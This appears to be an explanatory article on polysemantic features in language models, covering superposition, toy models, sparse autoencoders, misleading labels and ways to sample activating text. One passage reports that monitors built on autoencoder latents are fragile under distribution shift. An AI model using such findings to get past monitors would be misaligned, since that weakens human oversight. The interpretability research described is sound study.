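# Polysemantic Features in Language Models and How to Separate Them

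## What a polysemantic feature is

A polysemantic, or "mixed", feature is a neuron or learned direction inside a language model that responds to two or more kinds of input that no single concept covers. A monosemantic feature responds to only one kind. Both terms belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal parts of a neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An analyst who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the two is in the picture.

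### Tokens, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory, because later layers can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model turns the total into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

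In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "2017" can reflect the author's name in front of it. The MLP, or feed-forward network, works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. (Many newer designs also allow negative activations, so one neuron can respond strongly in both the positive and negative directions.) A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is well above zero, and the analyst chooses the threshold.

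The activations of all the neurons in a layer, for one token, form a vector. A direction is a fixed vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives the direction's value for that token. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while the direction (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's activation. A neuron is therefore a direction that lies along an axis. Most directions combine the activations of many neurons, and directions in the residual stream need not line up with any neuron.

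A dictionary latent has a different origin. The model's own training produces the neurons. Researchers obtain latents afterwards, by fitting a dictionary of directions to recorded activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active latents. Bricken and colleagues write the result as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

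where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations for one token, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that latent's activation and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. On any one token nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. The dictionary is usually larger than the layer: for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

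A latent for Arabic script shows how latents can differ from neurons. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the latent's responds to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. The latent's direction puts appreciable weight on 27 different neurons, so anyone who inspected only neurons would have missed it.

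The literature calls both neurons and latents "features", which causes confusion. A neuron is part of the model, whereas a latent belongs to one dictionary, and a second dictionary for the same layer may divide the layer's activations differently. Evidence that a model's neurons are polysemantic therefore does not show that its latents are, or vice versa.

### One concept or several

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) defines a neuron or latent as polysemantic if it is associated with multiple unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a monosemantic latent as an idealisation that is active only on text corresponding to one real-world feature. Real features approach this ideal to varying degrees.

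An invented feature will make this easier to discuss. No one has found it in a model, and the lines of text are made up too. It fires on the year in an author-year citation, on the symbol in a reported p-value (the statistic that scientific papers use to report how surprising a result would be by chance), and on the subscript in a formula. Guillemets mark the firing token:

- `Okafor and Lind («2017») measured the same effect in mice.`
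- `The treated group recovered faster («p» < 0.01).`
- `Let x_«i» be the weight of the i-th sample.`

Each of these groups of contexts is a mode of the feature. "Academic writing" covers all the modes but is a poor label for the feature, because academic writing also contains "hypothesis", "et al." and section headings, and the invented feature does not fire on any of those. A label is mainly for predicting when a feature fires, and a concept that covers the modes only by covering a great deal else does not predict that.

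Real cases are often less clear-cut. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for individual features, labels one neuron in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) as responding to abbreviations and years in citations or references. Abbreviations and years are different kinds of token, but both can be parts of a reference, so the label is weak evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers looks polysemantic if we sort by meaning, but Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that many such neurons simply detect the word. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that whether a neuron seems polysemantic can depend on what we count as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may follow a shared pattern. They also accept that some neurons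 really are polysemantic.

### What goes wrong when a label names one mode

Suppose someone labels the invented feature "citation years" because most of the text they looked at was citations. A colleague who then sees it active in the results section of a clinical trial may conclude that the model is representing citations there, when the text contains only p-values.

Some automatic labels are badly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa examined a latent from GPT-2 small that was automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs and responds about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Anyone who used that label to explain the model's behaviour would be wrong nearly every time they mentioned the latent.

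Monitoring has the same weakness, which can go unnoticed until the text changes. The invented feature would detect citations very well in history papers, which have many citations and few statistics, but a large share of its alarms would be false on medical papers, even with the same model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested monitors built on SAE latents under such shifts. The monitors separated the cases perfectly on the data they were built for, but their false-positive rate roughly doubled under each shift. This is evidence that the monitors are fragile, but the paper does not establish whether mixed latents are the reason. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) comes closer to the mechanism. It found latents that predict when a model will get a multiple-choice question wrong, but many were entangled with the question's format, its topic or the structure of the answer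 options. An alarm built on one of these latents would go off partly because of the question's layout.

Steering a model means adding some multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Because the addition cannot target one mode, strengthening the invented feature to get more citations would also push on whatever its direction does for p-values and subscripts. Even a label that fits the activating text can fail to describe the effects of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, took a latent in the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest contexts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. When they amplified the latent, the rate fell, reaching zero at the highest strength. At a middling strength, the model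 wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner switch, to a collective "we", when they steered in the opposite direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret this as one direction with different surface forms at different strengths, which differs from a mixture of contexts, but here too the label described only part of what the direction does.

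### Mixtures in real models

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reported the best-known mixed neuron in a language model, which they found in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a concept that covers all four but excludes most other text. Another neuron in the same layer responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Whether this second neuron is mixed is more arguable, because the concept "text meant for machines" covers most of what it responds to.

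That model was tiny, and its size might explain the mixing. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied larger and newer models in *NeuronScope*. They had GPT-4o describe the text that most strongly activates each neuron, split the descriptions into single conditions, and grouped the conditions by similarity. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B about 2.2 to 2.5. These counts probably overstate the mixing, because the sample was the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which are hardly typical, and because different groups can be related. For example, one Llama neuron had six descriptions that all concern programming, including the "#" that opens a Python comment, the "+" that marks an added line in a code change, and unfinished snippets of code. Researchers disagree about how common truly mixed neurons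 are in current models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons have one main job.

Latents can look mixed too, even though researchers train dictionaries largely to avoid that. Many public examples come from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind (2024) released for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia displays these latents with short labels that language models have written, along with the tokens each latent promotes, meaning those whose logits it raises most. Several sets of labels bear a strong resemblance to the invented feature:

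- A latent in layer 16 has three labels on Neuronpedia: statistical or probabilistic analysis, tokens before the year in an "et al" reference, and years in citations.
- For a latent in layer 13, Neuronpedia gives one label about statistical terminology in connection with authorship and publication, and another about notation with subscripts and superscripts in technical text or source code.
- Latent 12025 in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B appears on Neuronpedia as numeric sequences and mathematical expressions, as values less than one (which would include every p-value), and as scientific citations and data.

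There are also cleaner-looking latents for each ingredient of the invented mixture. Neuronpedia lists one with a label about subscripts in equations, and the token it promotes most is `_{`, which opens a subscript in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another, in a larger Gemma model, has two Neuronpedia labels, both about p-values or statistical significance.

### Why disagreeing labels are not proof

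Three labels that name different things suggest that the latent is a mixture, but they are far from proof, because labels also differ for reasons unrelated to the latent.

Some of the disagreement comes from the labeller. Neuronpedia's page for *oai_token-act-pair*, a labelling method adapted from OpenAI, shows the labels that three language models gave the same latent using that method. GPT-4o-mini's label is about economic agreements or negotiations, while the labels from GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are about places. The snippet next to all three labels is a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, and none of the labels fits it especially well.

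A latent's label also depends on the evidence the labelling model receives. The older method uses only activating text. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* provides 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens the latent promotes most. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a latent that the older method labelled as a mix of locations, political words and code. When the labelling model also received the promoted tokens, which were all cities, the label became "cities". Another latent's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token right after each peak activation was an 8.

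A latent in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B may be a case of the same kind. Its labels on Neuronpedia suggest a mixture of academic material, including statistical data, figures, tables, bibliographies and "citation closers". Yet its ten most promoted tokens are all closing brackets or quotation marks with a semicolon attached. Perhaps its single function is to predict the end of an enclosed item, whatever the subject.

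Labels that agree can still be incomplete. On Neuronpedia, four language models have labelled a latent in layer 12, and all four labels mention some version of mathematical symbols, LaTeX or the headings of technical documents. But the latent is active on 60% of tokens, and the labels don't describe what it does on most of them.

A label can also be wrong about a latent that is not mixed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia had labeled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

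Someone who suspects a mixture therefore has to look beyond the labels. It helps to understand first why models mix features, because different causes need different remedies. The next step is to read the text that activates the feature, both weakly and strongly, then write a description and score how well it predicts the activations. After that comes a test of whether modes that look unrelated have the same effect on the model's output. There is a reason to separate them only if their effects differ, and the separated parts then need checking too.

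## Why one direction responds to unrelated text

A neuron can respond to unrelated text for several reasons, and one model may contain examples of them all. The reasons leave different traces, and a method that separates one kind of mixture can fail on another. This section compares them by treating the invented feature that fires on citation years, statistical symbols and subscripts as a neuron.

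### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes polysemanticity, which is observed in individual neurons. Researchers often treat the two as the same, which prompted the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

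Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. They chose the features themselves. Each feature is one number in the input $\mathbf{x}$ and stands for a property such as "this token is a citation year". The number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the $n$ numbers into a shorter vector $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

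$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error on it costs. The counterpart in a language model would be how much the feature helps to predict the next token.

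A network with two dimensions for representing five features of unequal importance stored more of them as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing another feature lowers the loss because the network can then reproduce it, but overlap raises the loss because one feature's activity changes the readings of others. This interference does the most harm when several features are active together, which happens less often when features are sparse, so sparsity favours storing more.

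Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this produces a mixed neuron. If they are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the same triangle to store red, green and blue. For the invented feature, let the directions be (0.87, 0.50) for years, (−0.87, 0.50) for statistical symbols and (0, −1) for subscripts, and set $\mathbf{b}$ to zero. Any two of these directions have a dot product of about −0.5. The table's last two columns list the readings for years, symbols and subscripts, in that order.

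| Active | Stored vector $\mathbf{h}$ | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | (0.87, 0.50) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Symbol | (−0.87, 0.50) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Subscript | (0, −1) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Year and symbol | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because the spillover into the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel out. Without the ReLU, even the single-feature rows would be wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case, with two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation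 in each unexplained.

The second coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$ is a mixed neuron. Its value is 0.50 for both a year and a symbol, so we can't tell them apart from that neuron alone. We can tell them apart by the sign of the first coordinate, which is positive for one and negative for the other.

The errors in the bottom rows are rare when each feature is seldom active. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Two features are then active together on about 0.03% of tokens, with a squared error of 0.5 each time, and all three are active together on one token in a million. The average error is about 0.00015 per token. If the network instead gave years and symbols a dimension each and always guessed the average for subscripts, its error would be about 0.0099, some 65 times higher. The triangle's advantage shrinks as the features become more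 frequent, and disappears when each is active on a third of tokens.

Overlapping the modes of the invented feature causes even less error, because they never share a token. One token cannot be both a citation year and the `p` of a p-value, so the bottom two rows never occur and the triangle stores all three features without error. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on pairs of features that could not be active together, it likewise overlapped them, putting them in opposite directions. The argument is weaker for features that describe a whole passage, such as "this paragraph reports statistics", because several of those can be active at one token.

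If superposition is behind the invented feature, each mode should have its own direction, and the right combination of neurons should reveal that direction. The triangle can't reproduce the whole feature because its three directions add up to zero, so no neuron in that layout responds positively to years, symbols and subscripts alike. Real layers have far more dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. With thousands of neurons and many more features, some neurons will have positive weights for all three modes.

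It is harder to establish whether real models work this way. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their toy model would carry over. The hypothesis requires activations to be sums of a few feature directions, and Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that such sums fit the activations of several small language models much better than they fit control data. That supports one premise, but activations can be sparse sums even when there are fewer features than dimensions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a different premise, that a narrow layer can stand in for a much wider one. It trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to copy the outputs of a layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons, which had been learned from ordinary text. The copy was close, with a normalised error of 0.078, so eightfold compression is possible with features that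 nobody designed by hand.

Neither result identifies the cause of any particular mixed neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a mixed neuron does not by itself imply superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. An analyst who splits the invented feature into three interpretable latents learns more about how to describe it than about why it was mixed.

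### Which features have to share

Superposition explains why features share dimensions but leaves open which ones do. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of rationing. They define the capacity of feature $i$, the fraction of a dimension it gets, as

$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2}{\sum_j(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

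where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of the feature. The numerator grows with the feature's own length and the denominator with its overlap with others. A feature at right angles to all the rest has a capacity of 1. In the triangle each feature has 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three together use exactly the two dimensions available.

The features' total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, so giving one feature more leaves less for the others. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if even the last bit of a whole dimension reduces the loss by more than this amount. The network drops a feature if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. As a result, the most important features get their own dimensions, moderately important ones share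 dimensions, and the least important aren't represented.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a toy network with squared activations, in which the width of the middle band depends on kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a quantity is usually near zero and occasionally large, as sparse features are. If $k$ is the kurtosis and $v_i$ the importance of feature $i$, the features that share are those with

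$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold set by how scarce the dimensions are. When $k$ is 3 or less the band is empty, and every feature gets a whole dimension or none. Now take a feature that is zero on 99% of tokens and on the remaining 1% takes one of two opposite values. Its kurtosis is 100, and the band runs from about one fiftieth of $\lambda$ up to $\lambda$. Sparse features can therefore share over a wide range of importance.

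On this account, years, symbols and subscripts share a neuron because all of them are moderately useful to the model. How often they appear in the training text also matters. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were either almost fully represented or almost absent. A model trained mainly on history papers might therefore give citation years a dimension of their own and leave symbols and subscripts mixed. Training settings may matter too, since weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed how many features the network stored in the same experiments.

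### Mixing without any shortage

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. This happens most simply when the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. If years lie at (0.71, 0.71) and symbols at (−0.71, 0.71), the two directions are at right angles and do not interfere, yet the second neuron responds equally to both. With three features in three dimensions, a neuron can respond equally and positively to years, symbols and subscripts, which was not possible with the triangle.

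An analyst can undo a rotation completely. Reading along the two directions recovers both features at full strength even when they are active together, whereas in the triangle they came back at half strength. Rotation is expected in the residual stream, where no set of axes is special. MLP neurons are different because each applies its own ReLU or similar function. Elhage and colleagues explain that this makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons but does not guarantee it.

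Another cause is the loss function that language models train on. Bricken and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, which never coincide, and each has its own correct next token. The loss is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. If the neuron never fired, the model could only give each of the four tokens a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A useful neuron can do better in two ways:

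- It fires only on A. The model is then certain when A occurs and loses nothing, but in the other three quarters of cases it must guess among three tokens. The loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- It fires on both A and B. The model always has two candidates left, whether the neuron fires or not. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The mixed neuron gives a lower cross-entropy loss. This loss falls as the neuron's signal carries more information, and a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when it splits the possibilities in half. Halving the number of candidates on every token lowers the loss more than identifying a quarter of the tokens with certainty. If the loss were squared error (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer), both neurons would score exactly 0.5.

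The calculation depends on the contexts being equally common. If A made up half of the text and the other three a sixth each, the neuron that fired only on A would have the lower cross-entropy, about 0.55 against 0.61. So the example proves that cross-entropy can favour a mixed neuron, but not how often it does. Bricken and colleagues claim more broadly that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features in mixed form rather than fewer in clean form, and they base this on experiments as well as on this reasoning.

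In the experiments, Bricken and colleagues tried to build a language model with clean neurons. Since superposition spreads each feature over several neurons, they trained models to use few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one per token. With only one active neuron, there are no combinations to read, so superposition is impossible. The neurons were still polysemantic. As with the lone neuron in the calculation, the model did better when each active neuron covered several contexts ambiguously than when it covered one and ignored the rest. Bricken and colleagues had expected clean neurons but much worse performance, and they gave up on the approach. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained on squared error and so avoid this particular incentive.

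If the invented feature had this origin, it would raise the probability of the likely next tokens for all its modes at once, such as the bracket that closes a citation and the `<` that follows a `p`. In the extreme case, no other neuron in the layer would indicate which mode was present, so a dictionary fitted to that layer could not separate the modes. In ordinary models, many neurons are active on each token, and some of them may carry that information.

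### Chance at the start of training

A mixture may also arise by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that neurons can become mixed even when there are more than enough of them for each feature to have its own. Training begins with random weights, so each feature is initially slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the others, and training then increases that difference. If something also favours sparse activations, that neuron ends up representing the feature alone. Two unrelated features that are initially most correlated with the same neuron can both end up represented by it.

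A write-up of the same project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works out how often this should happen. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, a given pair of features has a 1/$m$ chance of starting with the same leading neuron, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. In half of these collisions the two features push the neuron in the same direction, and the resulting interference drives at least one of them out. In the other half they push it in opposite directions. The ReLU at the output then keeps them apart, so nothing in training undoes the sharing. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

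$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 mixed neurons. With 4,096 neurons, sixteen for every feature, it still gives 4. Experiments over this range followed the formula fairly closely. Avoiding accidental mixtures by adding neurons would require a number of neurons roughly equal to the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 for these 256. A small change to training might take less compute. One proposal in the write-up is to duplicate a mixed neuron, add a little noise to each copy and train further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. The write-up includes no test of this.

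Under this explanation, the invented feature's modes have nothing in common. If the model were retrained from different random weights, citation years might share a neuron with Korean text. The toy network does not match the feature exactly, because it puts at most two features on a neuron, one on the positive side and one on the negative, while the invented feature fires positively on all three modes. The write-up suggests that two features could also keep sharing a neuron if they never occur in the same context, because the model could then use the surrounding text to distinguish them.

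Two assumptions limit how far the result extends. The toy network's sparsity comes from an explicit penalty on activations, which is uncommon in language models, and its training data never contained two features at once. A commenter on the write-up predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes coincided. According to the reply, the result is sensitive to this, but most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. Even so, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* rates imperfect training as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition in real networks, since gradient descent often finds a solution that works well but is less tidy than the best one.

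### A hidden common property

The modes may be related. In each of the invented examples, `(2017)`, `(p < 0.01)` and `x_i`, the firing token is short and comes straight after an opening bracket or an underscore. If the neuron detects that pattern, it is broad rather than mixed. It should then also fire on the letter in `(a)` at the start of a list item and on `id` in the variable name `user_id`, even outside academic writing, and if it fires on neither, the explanation fails.

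The other obvious candidate, "academic text", is too broad, since the neuron ignores most academic writing.

A small arithmetic network shows how a tidy computation can look like a mixture. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network that learns to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A convenient method uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

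so some neurons track $x+y$ and others $x-y$. Someone who varied one number at a time would find a neuron that fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large, and might call it polysemantic. The neuron does have a single job, but in terms that the observer did not think of. Several challenges to superposition from 2026, including an account called "recursive generalization", likewise question whether the contexts of a mixed neuron are as unrelated as they look.

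A shared property can also be statistical. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy network on features that tend to occur together, and found that it preferred to keep them at right angles. When there wasn't room, it placed them side by side, and when space was tighter still it merged them. For two features $a$ and $b$ it then stored only the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded the difference between them. A merged pair is harder to deal with than a triangle, because the information about which feature was present has gone from that layer and no dictionary can bring it back. (A dictionary's own training can also merge features that often occur together, as *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues, even if the model kept them apart.)

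In real text, overlap between related features can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a toy network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Words that occurred in the same passages ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" also raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words often appear together. The names of the months formed a circle in order, and words with similar meanings formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them.

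Years, p-values and subscripts often appear in the same paper, but never in the same token. For a feature about the current token, the toy models predict that the three modes will get opposed directions, as in the triangle. For a feature about the surrounding passage, the work of Prieto and colleagues suggests that their directions will overlap positively, because the presence of one makes the others more likely. A neuron that responds positively to all three might therefore be responding to the kind of document as well as the token. That would make the mixture less arbitrary than it looks, though an analyst would still need to tell the three modes apart.

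Shared properties can't explain every case. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text, and it is hard to see what property, statistical or otherwise, the two have in common.

### Whether the pairings are arbitrary

Models trained separately on similar text should mix similar features if the statistics of the text determine the mixtures, and different features if random initialisation does. Elhage and colleagues raised this question in 2022, partly because random groupings would have let an analyst detect mixed neurons just by comparing models. In their toy models, however, correlations strongly influenced which features shared a dimension, which suggests that the groupings are not random.

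Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for mixtures shared by two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They searched for pairs of SAE latents, rather than neurons, whose directions overlap although their labels are largely unrelated. Many such pairs, including one that joins places with the data types of programming languages, have close counterparts in both models. The patterns also partly predicted the behaviour of larger Llama and Gemma models, where activity related to one member of a pair could shift the output towards the other. This did not hold for every kind of feature, and in some tests the effect exceeded a random baseline by only a few percentage points.

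The pairs may have something in common that the labels miss. Gong and colleagues had two language models check 459,229 of the shared pairs for less obvious connections, such as belonging to the same kind of situation or being cause and effect. At least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of them. In a stricter test, they gave a language model two pairs with equally dissimilar labels and had it choose the more related pair. The directions overlapped strongly in one pair and much less in the other. The model picked the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overlap is therefore somewhat correlated with relatedness, but for most pairs nobody has identified a connection.

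Gong and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view of polysemanticity as an incidental by-product of training. I think the results challenge only the view that it is entirely incidental. The number of shared pairs is not very informative, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains more than 500 million possible pairs and the search kept those that matched. The pairs were also judged unrelated from short machine-written labels, which are often wrong. The effects in larger models are better evidence, because those models were not used to select the pairs, and an accident of initialisation in Pythia-70M should have no bearing on Llama. The results most likely agree across models because all the models learned from similar text. If so, some of the pairings may reflect regularities of the kind that Prieto and colleagues found, too faint or too odd to notice from the labels,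 while others in the same model are accidents.

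## Reading the text that activates a feature

Short labels cannot settle whether a feature is mixed, so an analyst has to read the text that makes it fire. The procedure is the same for a neuron and for a latent:

1. Choose a corpus.
2. Run the model over the corpus and record the feature's activation on every token.
3. Keep some of the text around each token on which the feature fires.
4. Sample the strongest firings, and also some from each lower band of strength.
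5. Mark the firing token in every example.
6. Group the examples into modes.
7. Write a hypothesis for each mode, precise enough that it could turn out to be wrong.
8. Edit some examples to test the hypotheses, then check them against the whole corpus.

### Choosing the corpus

Suppose that in a mixed set of scientific papers, 60% of the example feature's firings are on citation years, 25% on statistical symbols and 15% on subscripts. These shares depend on the corpus as well as the feature. In history papers, the same feature might fire almost entirely on citation years and look monosemantic. A reasonable default corpus is text similar to the model's training data, plus any kind of text on which someone plans to use the feature.

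Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that whether a latent fires at all can depend on the choice of text. They ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text in chunks of 256 tokens, and 15% of the latents in a dictionary of about 131,000 never fired. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, 5% never fired. With 256-token chunks of text closer to the training data, 1% never fired. An analyst will notice a latent that never fires but will see no sign of a missing mode.

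The corpus also has to be large, because many features fire rarely. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample of text would probably contain neither. Ten million tokens would contain about 1,000 firings, enough to study both kinds of mention. The procedure therefore records every token first, then samples from those on which the latent fires.

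In models that read from left to right, a feature's activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Later tokens cannot make the feature fire, but they can suggest what the model was about to predict. Bricken and colleagues displayed four tokens on each side, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes examples with up to 32 preceding tokens. Four tokens are enough to recognise `Smith («2017»)` as a citation, but not to tell whether the feature fires only in medical papers.

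### How many examples to read

If the examples are a random sample of firings, the probability that $n$ of them contain no instance of a mode with share $s$ is

$$(1-s)^n$$

A random sample of 20 examples misses a 5% mode with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and a sample of 100 misses it with probability of about 0.006. It takes about 500 examples to make missing a 1% mode similarly unlikely. The invented feature's subscripts make up 15% of its examples, so a sample of 20 misses them only about 4% of the time.

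A reader is unlikely to recognise a mode from one instance, since a single odd example looks like noise. If it takes three examples to notice a pattern, a reader will miss a 5% mode in 92% of samples of 20 examples and in 12% of samples of 100. Estimates of the shares are also rough. If 15 of 100 examples are subscripts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

Published pipelines often use smaller samples than this. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 activating examples per latent, and Paulo and colleagues showed their labelling model 40. A random sample of 40 would miss a 5% mode 13% of the time. These pipelines have to limit the examples per latent because they describe many thousands of latents, but someone judging a single feature can read 100 or more.

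The formula assumes independent examples. Twenty subscripts from one physics paper are closer to one independent example than to twenty, and a boilerplate sentence repeated across a corpus can fill a whole sample. Bricken and colleagues limited this problem by taking only ten tokens from each passage.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Feature websites usually display the top activations first, and many analysts stop there, so they miss modes that activate the feature more weakly. The table divides 1,000 activations of the invented feature into four bands of equal width by activation strength. In this example, years activate the feature most strongly and subscripts most weakly.

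| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Years | Symbols | Subscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–75% | 180 | 40 | 0 |
| 25–50% | 220 | 110 | 20 |
| 0–25% | 120 | 100 | 130 |
| All | 600 | 250 | 150 |

The 80 strongest examples are all citation years, so the top 50 would make the feature appear to respond only to years. A random sample of 50 firings would include at least one subscript 99.97% of the time. Collecting more text makes the top examples even less informative, because with ten times as much text, the 800 strongest would all be years.

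Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only their top examples. They therefore divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. A team member rated the examples without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a latent. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

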